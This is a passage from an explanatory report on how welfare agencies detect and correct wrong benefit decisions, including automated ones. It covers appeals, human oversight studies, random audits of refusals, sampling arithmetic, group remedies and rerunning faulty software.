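| US federal guidance | No | Only under existing benefit law | Yes, where appropriate | Only through existing appeals |
| Ordinary PIP appeal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of these, only the ordinary appeal guarantees Dawn a new decision. Through the others, she could learn that a model drafted her points, which might make her more willing to challenge them. Those other rights matter more to someone refused a loan or a job, who often has no tribunal to go to.

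### Programmers who make rules

American law gives people notice and a hearing when an agency decides their case, and it lets the public comment when an agency makes a general rule. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that software escapes both protections because programmers often change policy when they translate it into code. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that weren't in the law.

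A hearing could restore one woman's coverage without stopping the rule from excluding others. Citron therefore proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, and that officials at hearings explain in detail why they relied on the computer. She also proposed that agencies test their software and make the code public.

Citron also proposed that courts weigh the cost of a procedure against its benefit to everyone it could help, not just the person appealing. Hiring an expert to examine Leo's formula might cost more than his extra budget is worth, so a court that counted only his interest would refuse to pay for one. But if the expert found that the formula gave too little weight to help at night, everyone who needs such help could benefit. The argument works only if the agency corrects the formula for everyone, which Australia's government did not do when tribunal members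 rejected Robodebt's averaging.

### Detailed and open-ended rights to contest

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should create an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They classify such rights by whether the law specifies the procedure in detail or leaves it open-ended, and by whether it also defines what would make a decision wrong.

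US law defines a credit card billing error and sets a procedure for disputing one. The customer has 60 days to write to the card company, which has to acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. The GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions, but it sets no form or deadline for the challenge, doesn't describe the reviewer and gives no standard for the review.

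An open-ended right to contest decisions can cover loans, jobs and benefits without a separate law for each, and it can adapt as technology changes. But the organisation that made the decision usually designs the review, and has little reason to make it easy to use or rigorous. A detailed procedure is easier to use and to check, but it can go out of date and may encourage weak complaints.

Dawn's appeal resembles the card dispute because it has deadlines, an independent panel and descriptors that define the right answer. The woman in the SCHUFA case could object to inaccurate data, but no rule defined what score she should have received. If a reviewer had looked at the same data and said the score was reasonable, she would have had trouble proving otherwise.

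This is a good reason not to replace benefit appeals with a general right to contest AI. A government that automated PIP could offer a human review under data protection law and claim that people still had a remedy. But claimants would have lost the most useful part of the existing appeal, the panel's power to apply the descriptors for itself.

### Can the person who signs catch the mistake?

Many policies rely on a human reviewer to notice when software is wrong. Ben Green examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight they require. Green thinks the policies also do harm, because they make faulty software look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee who signed off on the decision.

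Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy decide on job candidates or loans. Some got advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice.

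Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time.

Doctors can make the same mistake. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors trained in using AI six written cases, with advice from a chatbot that they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

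Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering about 1,900 arrests, that randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's assessment of the defendant. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. But following the algorithm's recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge.

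None of these studies tested officials who process benefit claims all day. The closest evidence is slightly older and comes from Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), who ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefit scandal. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. That fits Dawn's original benefit claim, in which the case manager accepted a health professional's points just as readily.

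A reviewer can also do harm by changing correct decisions. Suppose a model gets 20 of every 100 claims wrong. If officials review all 100 and reverse a quarter of the wrong results and a tenth of the right ones, they correct five mistakes and create eight, so wrong decisions rise from 20 to 23. With this model, review reduces errors only if officials are more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a right one.

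Challenges make the reviewer's job easier. If two thirds of challenged decisions are wrong, a reviewer improves the overall result as long as their chance of reversing a wrong decision is more than half their chance of reversing a right one. The selection effect that makes overturn rates misleading also makes reviewing decisions after a complaint more productive than signing off on every draft, though such reviews don't help people who don't complain.

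In most of these experiments, reviewers had only the file and the software's advice. Judging by the DWP's reconsiderations in 2019, requiring reviewers to contact the claimant before a refusal would probably correct more mistakes than requiring them to sign the refusal. Green would go further and make agencies prove, before they adopt an algorithm, that any human oversight they rely on works.

### Rights that few people use

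Individual rights help correct errors, but they also matter as a way of treating people with dignity, an idea the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw explored in a 1981 article on due process. On this view, the agency owes Dawn an explanation even if she never appeals, because it has made a judgement about how she lives. This is a good argument, but only for explanations and reviews that are sincere. The claimant who complained that officials "just read my letter and still said no" had a right to reconsideration but didn't feel respected by it.

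Supporters can also point out that a right may help many people even if few use it. The Austrian customer's complaint about a €10 phone contract led to a ruling that binds courts throughout the EU. One woman's complaint about her SCHUFA score led to another such ruling, on scores that lenders rely on heavily, although it took more than five years. Requests for explanations leave written records, which journalists and regulators can collect and compare.

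This works only if the case reaches a court whose rulings bind others and the agency obeys. For years, challenges to Robodebt met neither condition.

The rights are most useful to people who can't see that a decision is wrong. If a carer had been told "we looked at each week's pay separately", she or her adviser might have asked whether the law required averaging. Proper notice would have helped people in Michigan who learned of a fraud finding only after the deadline to appeal. Claimants can also correct a wrongly recorded fact more easily if they can see which facts the software used.

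These rights help much less with attrition, since most explanations and reviews are available only on request. Someone too ill or discouraged to appeal is unlikely to write to a data protection officer instead. An agency could reach those people by putting the explanation in the refusal letter, as Canada requires for systems with the greatest impact. The prohibition in the SCHUFA ruling also protects people who do nothing, if a regulator enforces it.

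An explanation can't reveal an error that everyone shares. Even if Norway's welfare agency had clearly explained why it stopped a claimant's payments, almost any lawyer she asked before 2017 would have told her the agency was right.

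## What can find the errors that appeals miss?

Without waiting for complaints, an agency can pick refused claims at random, decide them again, and count how many it got wrong. Every US state does this for unemployment insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs.

### How American states check denied claims

The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes the method. Each state sorts its denials into three lists: people who hadn't earned enough before losing their job, people disqualified by how their job ended (such as quitting without good cause), and people who didn't meet an ongoing requirement, such as being available for work. Every week, software draws a random sample from each list. Over a year, the state must investigate at least 150 denials of each kind. An investigator checks the agency's records and tries to contact the claimant, the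 employer and anyone else who knows the facts, such as a doctor or a trade union.

| Reason for denial | Denials, July 2022 to June 2023 | Wrongly denied | Wrongly denied and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough past earnings | 1.43 million | 11.3% (± 0.8) | 9.6% |
| How the job ended | 1.41 million | 11.1% (± 0.7) | 9.4% |
| A continuing condition | 3.30 million | 12.9% (± 0.7) | 10.8% |

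Applied to all 6.1 million denials, these rates imply about 740,000 wrong denials in a year. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *ETA Advisory File*, the last column leaves out mistakes that the agency had corrected, or the claimant had reversed on appeal, before the investigator finished. Comparing the two columns suggests that only about one in six wrong denials had been fixed by then, although some appeals were probably still in progress.

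Investigators also record what caused each error. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a guide from an American workers' rights group, compares two states where denials over past earnings were unusually often wrong. In Georgia, 35% of these denials were wrong, compared with 26% in California. Inaccurate wage records caused 98% of Georgia's errors, while nearly three quarters of California's came from mishandling a rule that lets claimants qualify on more recent earnings. California made some error in 97% of these denials but was still right to refuse most of them, because most claimants affected by that mistake wouldn't have qualified anyway. Georgia therefore needs better wage data, and California needs to follow its own procedure.

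The audit has weaknesses. Investigators examine only the type of reason the state gave for the denial. If the state denied someone benefits because she was unavailable for work, they don't check whether she had earned enough to qualify, so some people counted as "wrongly denied" may have been ineligible for another reason. Investigators also completed 43% to 57% of denied cases, depending on the type of denial, without interviewing the claimant, compared with 19% of paid claims. The U.S. Department of Labor says other records are enough to reach an informed decision. That is plausible for wages, but less so for a dispute about why someone quit, where the investigator may have only the employer's account.

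The audit also gives no current dollar figure for wrong denials. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot that estimated the loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits paid. The audit has no figures for 2021 because of the pandemic.

### Food assistance and the wrong incentive

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food, has a similar check. Each month, states randomly sample households whose applications they denied or whose benefits they suspended or ended. Reviewers then examine those decisions, mostly from the case record. In fiscal 2024, the error rate was 18% in Idaho, 40% in California and 82% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

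Georgia's rate also counts procedural failures, such as a letter that gives the wrong reason for a correct denial, so the state did not necessarily refuse food assistance to four eligible households for every ineligible one. Procedural failures matter because a household can't easily challenge a reason it was never given. But a single combined rate doesn't show how many families went without food assistance they qualified for. Unemployment insurance programs report the two kinds of error separately, which is much more useful. New Mexico's goal for the combined rate is 1%, according to the state Health Care Authority's *Quality Control Review Findings*.

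States have a much stronger reason to watch the payment error rate, which USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, put at 10.62% nationally for fiscal 2025. This rate covers households that received too much or too little, but not those that states wrongly turned away. From fiscal 2028, it will partly determine how much of the benefit bill each state pays. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state* calculates that 35 states may have to pay between 5% and 15% of their bill.

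Suppose a caseworker can't tell whether a family's payslips are complete. If she approves the claim and they turn out to be incomplete, she adds to the payment error rate. If she refuses an eligible family, the mistake can appear only in the other rate, which doesn't affect the state's share of the bill. A state can therefore measure wrong refusals carefully and still have a financial reason to make more of them.

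### The DWP checks only the claims it pays

Dawn couldn't appear in the DWP's main error statistics, because reviewers sample only claims that are being paid. For 2025–26 they reviewed 13,043 claims across six benefits, 1,384 of them for PIP, and interviewed most of the claimants by telephone. The DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending (£9.9 billion) through fraud and error, and underpaid 0.4% (£1.2 billion) through official error.

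DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) acknowledges that some refusals may be wrong, and calculates how much they could add to underpayments under two assumptions. Underpayments would rise by £8.4 million if refused PIP claims had the same error rate as claims in payment, and by £304.8 million if everyone refused had appealed and won as often as actual appellants do. At current rates, the first sum would pay the standard daily living rate for a year to about 2,100 people, and the second to about 76,000.

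The DWP calls its worst-case scenarios implausible, with good reason given the selection effect. But it has no better evidence for the lower figure, which assumes that officials judge people they refuse as accurately as people they pay. The department concludes that its estimates need no adjustment, since even £304.8 million is only about 0.1% of benefit spending. That reasoning may satisfy an auditor of its accounts, but it doesn't show how many refusals are wrong.

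A second series estimates how much more claimants could have received if they had given the DWP accurate information. Dawn's understated answer on the form is this kind of mistake. But according to the *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), the series uses the same sample of claims in payment, so it would count her only if she had already won an award.

### How many refusals would the DWP need to check?

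Fewer than one might expect. The usual formula for estimating a percentage from a random sample is:

**n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²**

Here *n* is the number of decisions to check, *p* is the error rate the auditor expects, and *d* is the margin of error the auditor will accept. The value of *z* depends on the confidence level, and for 95% it is 1.96. To estimate an error rate near 10% to within 2 percentage points:

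**n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 860**

The DWP refuses about 340,000 assessed new PIP claims a year, but that total hardly affects how many refusals need to be checked, provided they are chosen at random. But halving the margin of error to 1 percentage point takes four times as many decisions, about 3,460.

The DWP's reviewers already check more PIP claims than the 860 this would take. The DWP hasn't tried this, but assuming each refusal took a day and a half to check, including a conversation with the claimant, the work would occupy about six people for a year. Telephone interviews would cost less but be less accurate. In a 1991 American pilot on paid unemployment claims, telephone investigations cost about half as much as in-person ones, but in three of the four states they found only 60% as much overpaid money, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

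A national sample gives imprecise error rates for small groups. If 5% of the people refused need an interpreter, a sample of 860 will include about 43 of them. An error rate of 10% among those 43 would have a margin of about 9 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. To measure it within 2 points, the DWP would have to sample another 860 or so people from that group alone. American state figures have the same problem. California's rate for denials over continuing conditions was 36%, give or take 9 points.

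Small samples also miss rare systematic errors. Suppose a badly worded instruction causes one wrong refusal in every 1,000, or about 340 people a year. A sample of 860 has a 42% chance of including none of them, and a single case would look like an ordinary slip. An instruction that affects one refusal in 20 would turn up about 43 times in the same sample, and a reviewer who recorded causes should notice it.

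### What if the auditors disagree?

A larger sample doesn't correct for auditors' mistakes. Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong, and auditors recognise 80% of those but also mark 5% of the correct refusals as wrong. They will report an error rate of 12.5%. If only 2% of refusals are wrong, the same auditors will report 6.5%, more than three times the true rate.

The tribunal panels in Thomas and Genn's study split 60 to 40 on one finely balanced case, so auditors may disagree too. Two auditors could decide each claim separately, without seeing the original points, and a third could settle the cases on which they differ. The DWP should then publish the disagreements separately from the clear errors. Reporting "7% clearly wrong and another 6% on which reviewers disagreed" would be more honest than reporting "10% wrong". It would also show how far retraining could help, since some of the disputed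 refusals would still happen however much staff were retrained.

The auditors also need to speak to the claimant, or they will approve Dawn's refusal for the same reason the case manager did. They can't detect an error they share. If the DWP had audited refusals in 2015, reviewers trained on its reading of the descriptors would have approved the decisions that MH later proved wrong. Including a few outside lawyers and welfare advisers among the auditors would make shared errors less likely, though it might not have helped in Norway.

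### A warning from the Board of Veterans' Appeals

US veterans who are refused disability benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and then to a federal court. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Staff lawyers read these drafts and, if they found a legal error, wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the Board issued the decision.

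The lawyers read a random selection of drafts, so the programme was also an experiment. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the reviews had removed many mistakes, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have overturned fewer. The reviews had no appreciable effect on either, and with so many cases a worthwhile improvement would have been hard to miss.

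Ho and colleagues blame the design of the reviews. The Board also calculated its official accuracy rate from the lawyers' findings, so each error they reported made the Board look worse. The Board regularly reported accuracy above 90%, while the court found fault with most of the decisions veterans appealed. Both figures could be right, since veterans don't appeal at random. The reviews' failure to improve a random set of decisions is much stronger evidence that the lawyers were looking for the wrong things, or too few of them.

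(The comparison alone can't rule out every benefit. If judges learned from the letters and wrote better decisions in all their cases, the reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved together.)

The unemployment audit at least checks whether the claimant should have received the money. An audit of PIP refusals should do the same. The audits of assessors' reports don't, and a report can fail them because of the abbreviations it uses. The results of the PIP audit should go to someone whose own performance isn't judged by them. The DWP could also test the audit by tracking what happens to the decisions it selects, as Ho and colleagues did with the Board's audit.

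### Referring doubtful refusals automatically

An audit measures errors but corrects only those in the sample. To reach more people, an agency could send some refusals to an independent reviewer without being asked. Medicare Advantage does this, but only for denials that an insurer upholds after a patient's first appeal.

The tribunal could not handle all 340,000 PIP refusals, but reviewers outside the DWP's decision teams could check a tenth of them. If each review took two hours, including a call to the claimant, the 34,000 reviews would need about 40 full-time staff.

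The difficulty is choosing which cases make up the tenth. An obvious rule, picking people who fell one or two points short, would miss Dawn, who scored four points for mobility and needed eight. A rule that selected claimants who report severe anxiety, but whose files don't record whether they go out alone, would find her, but whoever writes that rule has to know already that this gap matters.

Software trained on past appeals to predict which refusals a tribunal would overturn could miss errors affecting people who seldom appeal. If people with learning disabilities rarely appeal, for example, the training data would contain few of their wrong refusals, and the software might rank similar cases as safe. The random audit would provide better training data. Reviewers should also receive some refusals chosen at random, without being told which ones, both to test the selection rule and to stop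 them assuming that every case they review is a mistake.

Referral can also hurt the people it is meant to help. A reviewer might conclude that a standard-rate award is too high, even though the claimant never asked for a review. The simplest answer is to refer only outright refusals, or to forbid reductions. Claimants should also be able to decline the call, since some will not want to answer more personal questions, such as how they wash.

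### Paying people while they challenge a decision

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Americans whose disability benefits end because officials think they have recovered can ask to keep receiving them during an appeal, but may have to repay the money if they lose. Scotland pays Short-term Assistance to people challenging a cut to their disability benefits, and they don't have to repay it.

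Continuing to pay people while they appeal costs less than it first appears to. Suppose 100 people appeal after losing the enhanced rate of daily living, at £114.60 a week, and each waits 37 weeks. Paying all of them costs about £424,000. If 80 win, the DWP would have owed them that money anyway, so the extra cost is the £85,000 paid to the other 20. But the prospect of another 37 weeks of payments will also attract weaker appeals. If another 50 people appeal and 40 of them lose, the extra cost triples to about £254,000.

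Governments can reduce the cost by reclaiming the money from people who lose, but this restores much of the original deterrent. Someone too anxious to appeal may be even more anxious about owing £4,240. A faster tribunal would cut the cost without deterring people, and a department that has to keep paying has more reason to want one.

The policy of continuing payments helps people stay in a process that might find errors, but it doesn't find errors itself. It also doesn't help new claimants like Dawn, who have no payment to continue.

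### Recording why each decision changed

Every overturned decision contains information that the DWP mostly throws away. Judges can currently pick only one main reason from a list, such as oral evidence. A better record would list separately which activity's points changed, which fact or rule changed them, whether the DWP could have known it at the time, and why it didn't. For Dawn, the panel would enter "following a journey", "needs a companion", "yes" and "assessor did not ask".

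American unemployment agencies show that this is practical. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page lists separate tables of wrong denials by cause and by who was responsible.

If the extra entries took five minutes per decision, recording them for the 34,400 PIP decisions overturned at hearings in 2023–24 would have taken judges about 2,900 hours. Busy judges may also pick whatever comes first on a menu, and a menu can't include a cause nobody has thought of. A short free-text box would let judges record other causes, and the tribunal could have two judges code the same 100 decisions to see whether they agree. Judges may object that their job is to decide appeals, not to advise one of the parties, though publishing the results would give both sides the same information.

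The codes also need a comparison. If journeys account for 30% of overturned decisions, the guidance on journeys may be wrong, or many claims may simply be about journeys. A random audit could show how often journeys come up in all refusals.

### One ruling for everyone affected

When one person proves an error that also affected others, a group remedy can spare them from proving it again. British benefit tribunals can choose a lead case from several appeals that raise the same issue, pause the rest, and apply the decision to all. That saves time but covers only people who have appealed.

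Class actions can go further, because one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the US Supreme Court struck down the rule the Social Security Administration used to decide children's disability claims. The agency had refused any child whose condition didn't match or equal an entry on its list of impairments, although an adult could still qualify by showing they couldn't work. The agency then had to offer new decisions to hundreds of thousands of children it had refused since 1980, whether or not their families had appealed, and more than 100,000 of them qualified.

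That remedy changed the rule, but officials still had to assess every child. Similarly, a court could declare that the DWP had misread a descriptor without knowing which claimants need company on a journey. The search that followed MH led to payments for fewer than one in 200 of the people whose files it covered, so a group ruling can achieve very little without a good way of finding the people it applies to.

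Group cases also take years, and lawyers need money to bring them. A settlement may give everyone the same modest sum, including people who would have won much more alone. Robodebt's victims first settled without seeing important government documents. A court can reduce these risks by requiring the agency to disclose its records before anyone settles and by letting individuals leave the group.

### Rerunning the software

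If software made the error, the agency may be able to find everyone affected in an afternoon. Suppose a program refuses a benefit to people with more than £6,000 in savings, and a tribunal finds that the program has been counting money in children's accounts, which the law excludes. The agency searches the records of the 40,000 people it has refused because of their savings and finds 3,000 whose total included a child's account. It reruns those 3,000 cases through the corrected program and finds that 1,100 of the people qualified.

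All this depends on how the agency stored the savings. If it kept each balance with the name of the account holder, the search is easy. If it kept only the total, it can't tell the 3,000 from the others and has to write to all 40,000, many of whom won't reply. To be able to rerun a decision years later, an agency needs to keep:

- the facts the program used, as they stood on that day, with the source of each;
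- the exact version of the program, including its rules, thresholds and settings;
- the result, and the rules that produced it;
- any change an official made, with the reason;
- what the agency later paid or demanded, and a way to reach the person.

This is harder with a language model like those behind chatbots. The agency would need the same model and instructions, and the supplier may have since withdrawn the model. A newer model might give different answers for reasons unrelated to the error.

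Sometimes an agency never had the correct information on file. Australia's government could have listed everyone whose debt was calculated from averaged pay, but it couldn't have worked out what they owed without their fortnightly earnings. In such cases the agency can still stop collecting the debts and contact the people on the list.

Keeping these records costs money, and a leak of ten years of disability claims would seriously harm the claimants. Data protection law also discourages agencies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But the faulty guidance on carers' earnings lasted more than ten years, and an agency that had deleted its records after two years would have had little to search. While people may still be owed money, restricting access to old files is better than destroying them.

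A rerun can also spread a new mistake as quickly as the old program spread the first, so the agency should have people decide a random sample of the altered cases by hand before it changes any payments. It must also decide whether to recover money from people the error overpaid. Recovering it will create new debts and appeals in an exercise meant to correct underpayments. Otherwise the public bears the cost, which seems fairer where the agency wrote the faulty program and the claimants told the truth.

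Finally, someone must be required to start the search for other affected cases. Australia's department repeatedly lost appeals over income averaging and could have searched for other debts calculated the same way at any time. A law could require an agency to run such a search, or publish its reasons for refusing, within a fixed period after a tribunal confirms an error in its software. Agencies will rightly object that one panel may be wrong, but they could appeal the ruling and suspend the disputed debts until the appeal is decided.

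| Check | Random errors | Systematic errors | Errors concentrated among people who don't appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of refusals | Measures how common they are, but corrects only those in the sample | Finds common ones, unless the auditors share the mistake | Yes, with separate samples for small groups |
| Automatic referral | Corrects some in the cases referred | Finds those that the selection rule happens to catch | Yes, unless the rule copies the pattern of past appeals |
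| Payment during a challenge | Helps more people get theirs corrected | Helps more test cases survive | Only for people who are losing an award and ask to keep it |
| Coded reasons for overturned decisions | No, because the tribunal has already corrected them | Yes, if enough appeals reveal the same cause | No |
| Group remedy | No | Corrects one that somebody has already proved | Yes, if the agency can trace them |
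| Software rerun | No | Corrects a known fault in the program | Yes, if the necessary facts are on file |
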